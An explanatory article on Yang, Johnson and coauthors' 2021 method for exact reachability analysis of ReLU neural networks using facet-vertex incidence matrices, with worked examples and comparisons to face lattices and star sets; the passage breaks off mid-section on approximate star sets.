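# Exact reachability analysis of ReLU neural networks with facet-vertex incidence matrices (Yang, Johnson and coauthors, 2021)

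## The problem: finding every output a network can produce

*Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence* (2021) is a seven-page paper on checking the safety of neural networks. Xiaodong Yang, Taylor T. Johnson, Hoang-Dung Tran, Tomoya Yamaguchi, Bardh Hoxha and Danil Prokhorov published it at the 24th ACM International Conference on Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC), Nashville, 19–21 May 2021. The method takes a bounded region of inputs and tracks it through the network as a collection of polytopes (convex bodies with flat sides). It stores each polytope as a list of its corners and a table of zeros and ones that records which corners lie on which sides. When a neuron cuts a polytope in two, the method uses the table to find the corners of both halves without reconstructing them from a list of inequalities.

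Yang and Johnson worked at Vanderbilt University. Tran came from the same Vanderbilt group and had moved to the University of Nebraska by the time of the six authors' next joint paper. The other three worked for Toyota, but sources differ on which part. Crossref, the registry behind most scholarly identifiers, lists the Toyota Research Institute, while *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues) lists "TRINA, Toyota NA R&D, Ann Arbor". The second is almost certainly right. TRINA is the Toyota Research Institute of North America, which was set up in Ann Arbor (Toyota, 2008). It lists Prokhorov as its deputy chief research officer, with service in Toyota's North American research arm going back to 2005. The similarly named Toyota Research Institute is a separate AI research company based in California. It also announced an Ann Arbor office, in *TRI Establishes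 Ever Deeper Roots in Ann Arbor Tech Community*, which may explain the mix-up.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

A neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Even three such neurons can hide a fault from a careful tester. Take one input x between 0 and 1, and the network

f(x) = 2000 · [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5005) + ReLU(x − 0.501)].

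The output is zero except for inputs between 0.5 and 0.501, where it climbs to 1 and falls back to zero. Suppose any output of 0.5 or more is dangerous. A tester who tries 1,001 evenly spaced inputs (0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on) gets zero every time, because the spike starts at one grid point, 0.500, and ends at the next, 0.501. A thousand random inputs would miss every dangerous output about 61% of the time.

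Testing gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Trying a hundred values for each of five inputs takes ten billion runs and still leaves gaps between the grid points. In *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) start from the fact that the number of possible inputs is essentially infinite, so no experiment can cover them all. A tester also can't assume that neighbouring inputs produce similar outputs, since well-trained networks sometimes react wrongly to very slight changes.

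A proof of safety therefore has to treat the whole input region at once. Write N for the network, I for the set of inputs of interest, and U for the set of outputs that must never occur. The reachable set N(I) contains the output N(x) for every x in I, and nothing else. Then

the network is safe on I if and only if N(I) ∩ U = ∅,

that is, if the reachable set and the unsafe set have no point in common. In their repair paper, Yang and colleagues let I be a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each input, and let U be the solution set of some linear inequalities Ay + b ≤ 0, or a union of several such sets.

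The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. Each takes five measurements of the relative motion of two aircraft and returns a score for each of five manoeuvres. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, including that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. For this property, I is the box of all situations in which the other aircraft is that far away, and U is the set of score vectors for which some other advice scores best.

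### A network made of flat pieces

What makes the exact reachable set computable at all is that a ReLU network is a patchwork of very simple functions. One layer computes y = ReLU(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b a vector of biases, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. For a given input, every neuron in the layer is either active (its weighted sum is positive and passes through unchanged) or inactive (it outputs zero). Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The layer then computes y = D(Wx + b), with no maximum left in the formula. For a network with two hidden layers and a fixed pattern of activity, the output is

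N(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

which multiplies out to Ax + c for a single matrix A and a single vector c. Functions of this form are called affine.

The inputs that share a pattern form a convex, flat-sided part of the box I. The pattern fixes whether each neuron's weighted sum is positive, and for inputs with that pattern the sum is an affine function of x, so each neuron contributes one linear inequality. A linear region is a largest convex part of I on which the network acts as a single affine function. The spike network has four linear regions: 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.5005 where the output rises, 0.5005 to 0.501 where it falls, and 0.501 to 1.

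An affine function maps a polytope to a polytope, so the reachable set is a union of polytopes, one for each linear region. Each polytope is convex, but their union usually isn't. The four linear regions of the spike network map to the point 0, the interval from 0 to 1, the same interval again, and the point 0, so N(I) is the interval from 0 to 1. The network is unsafe because this interval intersects the unsafe set.

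The difficulty is that there can be very many pieces. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, so each ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most patterns cannot occur, however, because their conditions contradict each other. In the spike network, for example, the second neuron cannot be active while the first is inactive, and only four of the eight patterns occur. By a classical result in geometry, n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This bound is far below 2ⁿ when d, the number of inputs, is small compared with n. A first layer of 50 neurons acting on five inputs can thus create at most 2,369,936 pieces, although it has 2⁵⁰, or roughly 10¹⁵, conceivable patterns. Later layers cut these pieces further, so the total can still grow very large.

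An algorithm can visit the pieces in more than one order. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) starts from one region of the input space and moves from neighbour to neighbour until the regions cover the whole input set. The 2021 method takes the more common approach of going through the network layer by layer and splitting sets at each neuron.

### Two descriptions of a polytope

Layer-by-layer analysis needs a way to represent polytopes, and the choice of representation determines which steps take little computation. If a hyperplane touches a polytope and the whole polytope lies on one side of it, the points where they meet form a face. In the terminology of *Combinatorial Aspects of Convex Polytopes*, faces of dimension 0 are vertices, faces of dimension 1 are edges, and the faces of dimension d − 1 in a polytope of dimension d are facets. A solid cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and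 6 facets. The face lattice is the set of all faces, ordered by containment.

One can describe a polytope by linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b, with one row for each facet, or by a list of its vertices, since every polytope is the convex hull of its vertices, the smallest convex set that contains them. Either description determines the polytope completely, but a ReLU layer requires two operations, and each is easier with a different description.

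The first operation is the affine map Wx + b. This is easy with a vertex list, because the new polytope is the convex hull of the mapped vertices. With inequalities it is harder unless W is invertible. If the map flattens the polytope, as happens whenever a ReLU sets a coordinate to zero, the algorithm has to eliminate variables from the system, and the number of inequalities may grow steeply. The second operation is the cut, which separates the part of the polytope where a neuron's weighted sum is positive from the part where it is not. The algorithm can make the cut by adding a row to a system of inequalities. With vertices, it has to find the new corners, which appear where the cutting hyperplane crosses an edge, but a list of vertices doesn't show which pairs are joined by an edge.

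Switching descriptions before each operation can take too much computation to be practical. One reason is size. A d-dimensional cube needs only 2d inequalities but has 2ᵈ vertices, which means 10 against 32 in five dimensions and 40 against 1,048,576 in twenty. The cross-polytope, the higher-dimensional relative of the octahedron, reverses these numbers, so neither description is always the smaller one. Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2008) also showed, in *Generating All Vertices of a Polyhedron Is Hard*, that unless P = NP, no algorithm can list all vertices of every polyhedron in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list. Their theorem concerns polyhedra that may be unbounded, so it does not directly cover the bounded ones that arise from a box of inputs. For those, the stronger argument is the exponential gap in size, which a method that converts at neuron after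 neuron has to deal with each time.

The facet-vertex incidence matrix is a way to avoid this: the algorithm works with vertices, and the matrix supplies the missing information about edges.

### What kind of answer a method gives

Many verification methods compute an over-approximation of N(I), a simpler set that contains N(I) and perhaps other points. If this larger set misses U, the network is safe. If it intersects U, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of outputs that the network never produces. The crudest version, interval arithmetic, gives each neuron a range and combines the ranges as though the neurons varied independently. For the spike network, it gives an output range of −1998 to 1998, when the true range is 0 to 1. It therefore cannot rule out an output of 2, although the exact set does.

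Better over-approximations lose much less than this, but their errors build up from layer to layer. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that two well-known over-approximating methods, DeepZ and DeepPoly, failed to verify many ACAS Xu properties for this reason. They add that exact analysis is also useful for measuring how loose an approximation is, which requires knowing the true set. Over-approximating methods are sound, meaning that any network they declare safe is safe. Exact methods are also complete, meaning that they settle every case given enough time.

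A method can be exact without computing the reachable set. Reluplex, the program of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLUs, and it either returns one input that violates the property or reports that none exists. On the spike network it might return x = 0.5004, where the output is 0.8. A reachability method computes all the outputs, and by tracing the unsafe ones back to the inputs it can show that the unsafe inputs are exactly those between 0.50025 and 0.50075. That is far more useful to an engineer who has to repair the network, and the same set N(I) can be checked against any number of unsafe sets U. Computing the full set takes more work, though, because the method has to account for every piece. A solver can stop at its first counterexample, and Katz and colleagues found that theirs could often ignore many of the ReLUs.

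### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The claim was right, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Showing that the problem is in NP requires a short certificate for every "yes" answer. The original proof used an input that violates the property as the certificate, without bounding the number of digits needed to write it. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activity pattern, which records whether each ReLU is active. Once the pattern is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The other half of the proof encodes logical formulas as networks to show that the problem is at least as hard as any in NP. Here, Sälzer and Lange repaired the step that makes real-valued inputs behave like true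 and false.

Their stronger results show that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed bound, but this helps little because the number of patterns to try still doubles with each added neuron.

Unless P = NP, then, no algorithm decides safety in polynomial time for all ReLU networks. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't tell us how long a particular network with five inputs will take. Katz and colleagues themselves expected poor performance in the worst case but often reasonable performance in practice. NP-completeness also applies only to yes-or-no questions, and computing the full reachable set is a different task. It is at least as hard as deciding safety, because anyone who has the set as a list of polytopes can compare each one with U by a linear program. Even if P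 = NP, an algorithm that lists the pieces one by one would need exponential time whenever there are exponentially many of them. A better representation of polytopes can reduce the computation needed for each piece, but not the number of linear regions.

### The earlier methods

The incidence matrix was the latest of several attempts by overlapping teams to reduce this computation. In 2017 Xiang and colleagues described each set by inequalities and, for a layer of n neurons, went through all 2ⁿ activity patterns. The Vanderbilt group then spread the work over several processors, in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, and in 2019 applied star sets to neural networks. Star sets, which the group took from earlier work, represent a set as a centre plus a combination of basis vectors whose coefficients obey linear inequalities. *Reachability Analysis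 for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) returned to polytopes and addressed the cutting step by storing the faces of every dimension. The 2021 paper stores only which vertices lie on which facets. Tran, Yang and Johnson all worked on both star sets and the incidence matrix. Yang's 2022 dissertation, *Reachability Analysis and Repair of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems*, whose committee Johnson chaired, builds one framework around the matrix and the face lattice.

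## Computing the reachable set, step by step

### The matrix and the face lattice

The facet-vertex incidence matrix (FVIM) of a polytope has one row for each facet and one column for each vertex. An entry is 1 if the vertex lies on the facet and 0 if it doesn't. According to the summary in Yang and colleagues' repair paper, the 2021 method stores this matrix together with the coordinates of the vertices.

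A cube's matrix has 6 rows and 8 columns, giving 48 entries of one bit each. The group's 2020 method uses the face lattice instead, which has 26 proper faces for a cube (all its faces except the cube itself). Each face in the lattice is a record with links to the faces directly above and below it, and there are 48 links between the cube's proper faces. For a box in five dimensions, such as an ACAS Xu input set, the matrix has 320 entries, while the lattice has 242 proper faces and 800 links between them.

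The matrix also determines the faces with dimensions between those of a vertex and a facet. Every proper face is the intersection of the facets that contain it, so an algorithm can find a face's vertices by choosing the rows for those facets and collecting the columns that have a 1 in all of them. In the cube's matrix, the rows for the top and the front both have a 1 in two columns, which correspond to the two ends of the edge where those sides meet.

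The incidence matrix saves the most work when a hyperplane cuts the polytope. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the same cut with a face lattice. The algorithm starts with the edges whose ends lie on opposite sides of the hyperplane and works up to higher-dimensional faces, since any face that contains a cut face is also cut. For each face that the hyperplane crosses, it creates a new face one dimension lower. Then it divides the old lattice in two and attaches the new faces to both halves. In the paper's example, a plane separates one corner of a tetrahedron from the other three. The plane crosses three edges, three triangular sides and the solid, so the lattice gains seven faces. An incidence matrix needs only three new columns, for the new corners, and one new row, for the new side.

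### Cutting a square

A network with two inputs and one layer of two neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,  y₁ = ReLU(z₁),  y₂ = ReLU(z₂).

The inputs fill the square with corners v₁ = (−1, −1), v₂ = (1, −1), v₃ = (1, 1) and v₄ = (−1, 1). In two dimensions the facets are just the sides, so the matrix is:

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
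| right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| top | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm first applies the layer's weights and biases to each vertex of the square. The four vertices move to (−3, 0), (−1, 2), (1, 0) and (−1, −2) in the plane of z₁ and z₂. The incidence matrix does not change, because the affine map sends each side of the square, with its vertices, to a side of the new figure.

Next, the algorithm checks the values of z₁ at the corners, which are −3, −1, 1 and −1. An affine function on a polytope takes its largest and smallest values at vertices, so z₁ ranges from −3 to 1 over the square. If no vertex had a negative value, the neuron would leave the set unchanged. If no vertex had a positive value, the algorithm would set the first coordinate of every vertex to zero. Here both signs occur, so the algorithm has to split the square.

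The new vertices lie on the edges that join a positive vertex to a negative one. To find these edges, the algorithm uses the fact that an edge joins two vertices of a polytope exactly when no third vertex lies on all the facets they share. The only positive vertex, v₃, shares the right side with v₂ and the top with v₄. Neither side contains a third vertex, so edges join v₃ to both. It shares no side with v₁, so no edge joins them. In a cube, the two ends of an edge share two facets. Opposite vertices of one facet share only that facet, which has two other vertices, and opposite vertices of the whole cube share none.

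If F is the incidence matrix, FᵀF contains the number of facets shared by each pair of vertices. For many polytopes, this count is enough to identify the edges. In a d-dimensional box, for example, an edge joins two vertices exactly when they share d − 1 facets. The same rule works for the pieces of a box as long as no cut passes through an existing vertex. If cuts do pass through vertices, the count can produce false edges in five or more dimensions, and the algorithm needs the full test with the third vertex.

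Along an edge, z₁ changes at a constant rate, so interpolation gives the point where it reaches zero. If z₁ has the value s at vertex u and the opposite-signed value s′ at vertex v, the new vertex is

u + t(v − u), with t = s / (s − s′).

From v₃ to v₂ the value falls from 1 to −1, so t = ½ and the new vertex is p = (1, 0). On the edge from v₃ to v₄ the algorithm finds q = (0, 1) in the same way. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023) applies the same interpolation to all the linear regions of a network at once, on a graphics processor. Its program keeps an explicit list of edges, so it doesn't have to derive them from facets.

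The algorithm can now fill in a matrix for each half. A new vertex lies on every facet that contains both ends of its edge, and on the cut. Its column is therefore the entry-by-entry product of the two old columns, with a 1 added in the row for the cut. Each half keeps the vertices on its own side and drops any facet that has no vertex strictly on that side. The positive half is a triangle:

| | v₃ | p | q |
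|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| first cut | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The negative half is a pentagon:

| | v₁ | v₂ | p | q | v₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| first cut | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron is active on the triangle, so the algorithm leaves the triangle unchanged. On the pentagon the neuron outputs zero, so the algorithm sets the first coordinate of all five mapped vertices to zero. They become (0, 0), (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −2). The pentagon collapses into the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2), and the other three vertices are now interior points of that segment.

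This collapse causes no problem because the algorithm keeps the pentagon's matrix, which still describes the pentagon of inputs, and each input vertex stays paired with its point in the flattened image. Yang and colleagues do the same with the face lattice when a layer maps a set into fewer dimensions. They keep the whole lattice, including faces of higher dimension than the new space, so that later cuts can still use the geometry of earlier layers.

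### When a vertex lies on the cut

The second neuron acts on both pieces. On the triangle, z₂ is 0 at v₃, 1 at p and −1 at q. On the pentagon, it is 0 at v₁, 2 at v₂, 1 at p, −1 at q and −2 at v₄. So the line z₂ = 0 passes through an existing corner of each piece.

A vertex with the value zero belongs to both halves. It gets a 1 in the row for the new cut, and the algorithm creates no new vertex on the edges that end there, since those edges don't run from a positive to a negative value. If a set has vertices at zero but none on one side, the hyperplane only touches it, and the algorithm doesn't split it. (A computer with finite precision can misjudge whether a value is exactly zero.)

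In both pieces, only the edge from p to q has ends of opposite sign, and the new vertex is r = (0.5, 0.5). The triangle splits along the line from v₃ to r, and the pentagon along the line from v₁ to r. The left side of the square touches the positive half of the pentagon at v₁ but has no vertex strictly inside that half, so the rule for dropping facets removes its row from that half's matrix. The positive half is a quadrilateral whose sides lie on the bottom and right sides of the square, the first cut and the second cut.

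After setting z₂ to zero on the two negative halves, the algorithm has four pieces:

| Corners of the input piece | Active neurons | Outputs (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) | both | triangle (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) |
| (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) | first only | segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) |
| (−1, −1), (1, −1), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) | second only | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
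| (−1, −1), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1), (−1, 1) | neither | the point (0, 0) |

The reachable set is the union of the four outputs. The segment along the y₁ axis is a side of the triangle, so the union consists of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2), whose upper half lies outside the triangle. The set isn't convex, and any convex over-approximation of it would include points such as (0.5, 1), which the network never produces.

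For a deeper network, the algorithm repeats this procedure at each hidden layer. It applies the next layer's weights and biases to the output vertices of each of the four pieces, leaves the four incidence matrices unchanged, and checks the signs of the vertices at the next neuron. After the last hidden layer, it applies one more affine map and stops, because the output neurons have no ReLU to split on.

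### Tracing unsafe outputs back to the inputs

The outputs alone don't determine which inputs produced them. In the example, one piece covering about 44% of the square maps to the single point (0, 0). The algorithm therefore has to keep track of which inputs produce each output piece during the computation.

*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* represents each set as a polytope of inputs with a matrix M and a vector d, which map an input x to its current image Mx + d. Each layer with weights W and biases b replaces M by WM and d by Wd + b. When a neuron is inactive on a set, the algorithm sets its row in M and its entry in d to zero. The algorithm can cut the polytope directly in the input space because neuron k receives zero where row k of M times x, plus entry k of d, equals zero, which is a linear equation in x.

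After the affine map in the example, M has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and d = (−1, 0). On the quadrilateral, where only the second neuron is active, M has the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1), and d = (0, 0). This M has no inverse, so the algorithm couldn't reconstruct the quadrilateral from its image, but it has already stored the quadrilateral.

In their paper on convolutional networks, Yang and colleagues instead connect the image to the input by pairing each image vertex with the input vertex it came from and splitting both lists together. These pairs are equivalent to M and d because an affine map on a full-dimensional polytope is determined by its values at the vertices. An algorithm can therefore compute either record from the other.

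Suppose that any output with y₂ ≥ 1.5 is unsafe. The triangle of outputs reaches only y₂ = 1, and two of the other pieces have y₂ = 0 throughout. The remaining piece is the quadrilateral, on which y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Its corners v₁, v₂, p and r have the values 0, 2, 1 and 0, so v₂ is the only unsafe corner. The algorithm cuts the quadrilateral along x₁ − x₂ = 1.5 with the same operation it uses for neurons. This adds one vertex halfway along the edge from v₂ to p, at (1, −0.5), and another a quarter of the way along the edge from v₂ to v₁, at (0.5, −1).

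The unsafe inputs are therefore exactly the triangle with corners (1, −1), (1, −0.5) and (0.5, −1), which is 1/32 of the square. The triangle's corners map to (0, 2), (0, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), so the algorithm also gives the exact range of unsafe outputs. In their repair work, Yang and colleagues use such pairs of unsafe input and output vertices to measure how far the network is from being safe.

If several inequalities define the unsafe set, the algorithm cuts the output polytope with each in turn and keeps the unsafe side. The polytope is safe if nothing remains after the last cut; otherwise, the remaining part is unsafe. Checking only the vertices would not be enough in this case, because a small unsafe set can lie inside the polytope without containing any of its vertices.

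### The number of pieces

Each neuron splits a set into at most two, so a network with n ReLU neurons produces at most 2ⁿ sets, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. The order of the neurons within a layer does not affect the result, because each acts only on its own coordinate.

The example reaches this maximum, with four pieces from two neurons. A third neuron in the same layer could not raise the number to eight, because three lines divide a plane into at most seven parts. With many neurons and few inputs, most neurons' hyperplanes miss most pieces. Yang and colleagues' algorithm uses this to avoid needless checks. For each set, it lists the neurons in the layer whose hyperplanes cut the set, splits the set along one of those hyperplanes, and passes the rest of the list to the two parts. A hyperplane that doesn't cut a set can't cut part of it, so the list gets shorter with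 every split.

The number of output sets also grows with the size of the input set. In the same paper, Yang and colleagues varied the three colour channels of one pixel in an image from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. A variation of 0.02 in either direction gave 42,931 output sets, 0.06 gave 766,849, and 0.10 gave 2,722,864. With three channels, the widest input box has 125 times the volume of the narrowest, and it produced about 63 times as many sets. These runs used a face lattice, but an incidence matrix would not have reduced the counts, since both structures store the same pieces.

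Later work gives some reason to expect that the individual matrices stay manageable. According to *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026), a linear region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, regardless of the network's width or depth. With five inputs, the average is at most ten, the number of facets of a five-dimensional box. This result does not bound the worst case, and it limits the rows of the matrix rather than the columns. The columns are the more serious problem because they correspond to vertices, whose number grows exponentially with the input dimension. Math Institutes' *Exploiting Combinatorial Regularity for ReLU Neural Networks* notes this growth for the full collection of regions.

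### Working on the pieces in parallel

After the algorithm splits a set, it can process each half independently. Different processors can therefore carry different pieces through the rest of the network, and a program only has to collect the results at the end. The 2020 paper on face lattices already included two parallel algorithms. For their convolutional networks, Yang and colleagues also divided the input set into several parts before starting, which gives the processors independent work from the first layer. However, one part may split into thousands of pieces while another hardly splits at all, so some processors may finish early.

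The group's public software, *Veritex*, lets the user choose between the incidence matrix and the face lattice, and runs either one with parallel workers and a shared state. Its demonstration computes both the exact reachable set and the exact unsafe inputs for a network with three inputs and eight layers of seven neurons each.

The computation can run out of memory before it runs out of time. An algorithm that finishes each layer for all the sets before moving to the next must hold every piece in memory at once, along with its vertices and matrix. In their repair paper, Yang and colleagues switched to a depth-first search, which follows one set through to the output layer before starting the next. The algorithm then stores only the sets still waiting along the current path, and it can discard each finished piece once it has recorded any unsafe inputs.

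## Choosing between incidence matrices and star sets

Like incidence matrices, star sets avoid converting between vertices and inequalities, but they do so by keeping the inequalities and never computing vertices. The algorithm solves an optimisation problem whenever it has to find how far a set extends. Which method needs less computation depends mostly on how many inputs vary.

### How a star set passes through a network

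A star set has a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are its basis vectors, and a system of linear inequalities on the coefficients a:

Θ = { c + Va : Ca ≤ d }.

For the square in the worked example, c can be the origin and V the identity matrix, with the four inequalities −1 ≤ a₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ a₂ ≤ 1. The coefficients are then the two inputs.

Tran and colleagues show that an affine map with weights W and biases b replaces c with Wc + b and V with WV, without changing the inequalities. In the example, the centre moves to (−1, 0) and the basis vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1). The input to the first neuron is therefore −1 + a₁ + a₂.

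To split the set at this neuron, the algorithm copies it and adds one inequality to each copy. The positive half gets a₁ + a₂ ≥ 1. The negative half gets a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, and the algorithm also sets the first entry of its centre and of each basis vector to zero. The positive half is the triangle from the worked example. It has five inequalities, two more than a triangle needs, because the algorithm keeps the lower limits on a₁ and a₂ even though they are now redundant.

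V and c hold the same information as the matrix and vector that the 2020 face-lattice paper uses to map each input piece to its image. The two methods differ only in how they describe each piece. Both split a piece where a neuron's weighted sum is zero, so they produce the same pieces and the same exact reachable set.

Star sets also make it easy to trace unsafe outputs back to the inputs that produce them. The algorithm adds the inequalities of the unsafe set to those on a, and the coefficients that satisfy all of them are the unsafe inputs. This does not give the corners of the unsafe input region, which Yang and colleagues use as training examples when they repair a network. A star-set program would have to compute them separately.

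### Two ways to find a neuron's range

Before splitting a piece, the algorithm checks whether the neuron's weighted sum takes both signs on it. With star sets, this requires solving two linear programs, which minimise and maximise the sum subject to Ca ≤ d. For the second neuron on the triangle, the sum is a₁ − a₂. The solver finds a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of −1 at (0, 1), which are the vertices p and q of the worked example. The 2021 method doesn't have to search for these vertices, because it keeps all the vertices in memory and takes the largest and smallest values of the sum at them.

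With exact star sets, a split adds an inequality to the linear program but no variable, so an ACAS Xu problem has five variables in every layer and at most 310 inequalities. This weakens the objection in Yang and colleagues' repair paper that linear programs in this field usually have many variables. The main burden is the number of programs, which can reach 100 for each piece that enters a layer of 50 neurons.

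The vertex method computes bounds quickly but does more work than star sets at splits and affine maps. At each split, it has to find the edges that cross the hyperplane, compute the new vertices and fill in two matrices, while a star-set program appends a constraint row. At each affine map, a box with five varying inputs has 32 vertices to multiply by the weight matrix, while its star set has only a centre and five basis vectors.

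### Why the number of inputs matters

These requirements are small for five inputs, but each additional input doubles the number of vertices of a box while adding only two inequalities. The table gives the size of one uncut box as it passes through a layer of 50 neurons, at eight bytes per number. The fourth column includes only the vertices' coordinates in that layer, not the incidence matrix.

| Varying inputs | Vertices | Inequalities | Memory for vertices | Memory for star set |
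|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.2 kB | 1.8 kB |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 12.8 kB | 2.9 kB |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 410 kB | 6.2 kB |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 419 MB | 15 kB |
| 784 | 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶ | 1,568 | impossible | 10 MB |

The last row corresponds to a 28-by-28 greyscale image in which every pixel may change a little. The possible images form a box with too many vertices for any computer to store, so the vertex method fails before processing the first neuron. A star set represents the box easily, but the number of pieces may still make an exact analysis infeasible.

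Cuts can also add vertices, but the growth is moderate in low dimensions. By a classical theorem, a five-dimensional polytope with n facets has at most (n − 3)(n − 4) vertices, which is 42 for ten facets and 272 for twenty.

The incidence matrix suits networks with a handful of varying inputs, such as ACAS Xu and many small controllers, while star sets suit inputs with dozens or hundreds of dimensions. For box-shaped input sets, star sets probably become the better choice between five and twenty inputs, depending on the linear-program solver and how often the star-set program calls it.

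The shape of the input set also matters. If the limit applies to the total change across all 784 pixels instead of to each pixel, the set has only 1,568 vertices but 2⁷⁸⁴ facets, so its incidence matrix has too many rows. A star set can still describe the input set, because it can have more coefficients than the space has dimensions. With one coefficient for each pixel's increase and one for its decrease, 1,569 inequalities are enough.

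### Images with a few changing pixels

The relevant dimension is that of the input set, which can be much smaller than that of the image. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but if only the three colour channels of one pixel vary, the input set is a three-dimensional box with eight vertices, each of which is a whole image. The network's layers may map these eight images into spaces with thousands of dimensions, but neither an affine map nor a ReLU can raise the dimension of the set itself. This is why Yang and colleagues could analyse image networks exactly in their one-pixel tests.

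The same reasoning applies to some changes that affect every pixel. For example, if every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount, the input set is a line segment, which has only two vertices.

Verifying changes to one pixel gives a much weaker guarantee than verifying changes to the whole image, and the number of pixels cannot rise far. Five greyscale pixels give 32 vertices, but five colour pixels give 32,768. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also verifies changes to selected parts of an image. Its program ranks the input values by how strongly they push the network towards one particular wrong answer, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. It then searches for the longest run of top-ranked values that can all change without that wrong answer overtaking the right one. On MNIST, a set of images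 of handwritten digits, the selection averaged about 121 pixels. A box in 121 dimensions has about 2.7 × 10³⁶ vertices but only 242 inequalities. Wang and colleagues used the star-set methods in NNV, the Vanderbilt group's verification program.

### Solving fewer linear programs

Much of the case for the incidence matrix rests on the computation that linear programs require, but a star-set program can avoid solving many of them. Bak, Tran and colleagues had already shown how in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020). Their program, nnenum, explores the same pieces as NNV, and the reported count for both was 338,600 on one ACAS Xu problem.

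One technique is to store a sample point with each star set. If the neuron's weighted sum is positive at the sample, the solver only has to find the sum's minimum over the set. If the minimum is zero or more, the neuron doesn't split the set. If it is negative, the neuron splits the set, and the point where the minimum occurs becomes the sample for the negative half. This replaces two linear programs with one, except when the sum at the sample is exactly zero.

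Often the program doesn't need a solver. Alongside each star set it keeps a zonotope, which is the image of a box under an affine map. The zonotope goes through the same affine maps as the star set but is never cut, so it always contains the star set. The program can compute the zonotope's range in any direction with a simple sum. In the worked example, a neuron computing x₁ + x₂ + 3 would have a range of 1 to 5 over the original square. Because this range is positive, the neuron must be active on every piece of the square.

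The zonotope becomes less useful as cuts accumulate because it doesn't shrink with the star set. Bak and colleagues therefore shrink the underlying box after each split. For the triangle, the new inequality is a₁ + a₂ ≥ 1. Each coefficient is at most 1, so each must also be at least 0, and the box shrinks to a quarter of its area. The range of a neuron computing x₁ + 0.5 then narrows from [−0.5, 1.5] to [0.5, 1.5], so the program can rule out a split. Bak and colleagues also tried finding the tightest possible box, which takes two linear programs per input. On ACAS Xu, the rougher calculation, which uses only the newest inequality, worked better overall.

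Computing the ranges of all the neurons in a layer at once, right after the affine map, also saves work. As in Yang and colleagues' face-lattice algorithm, the program then doesn't have to recheck neurons that cannot split the set after other neurons have split it. For neurons that do split the set, the program has to recompute the ranges in both halves, but early checking still gave a slight improvement overall.

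These techniques considerably weaken the argument against star sets. With five inputs, computing a zonotope's range by addition takes no more work than checking 32 vertices. Linear programs are still needed where the zonotope's range includes zero, which is the case for every neuron that splits a set. Producing 338,600 pieces takes 338,599 splits, each with at least one linear program. The vertex method still has an advantage there, but a much smaller one than if star sets needed two linear programs for every neuron.

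### Approximate star sets

Star sets also have an over-approximate form, which doesn't split at all. When a neuron's weighted sum x ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the algorithm adds a new coefficient y for the neuron's output, with three inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

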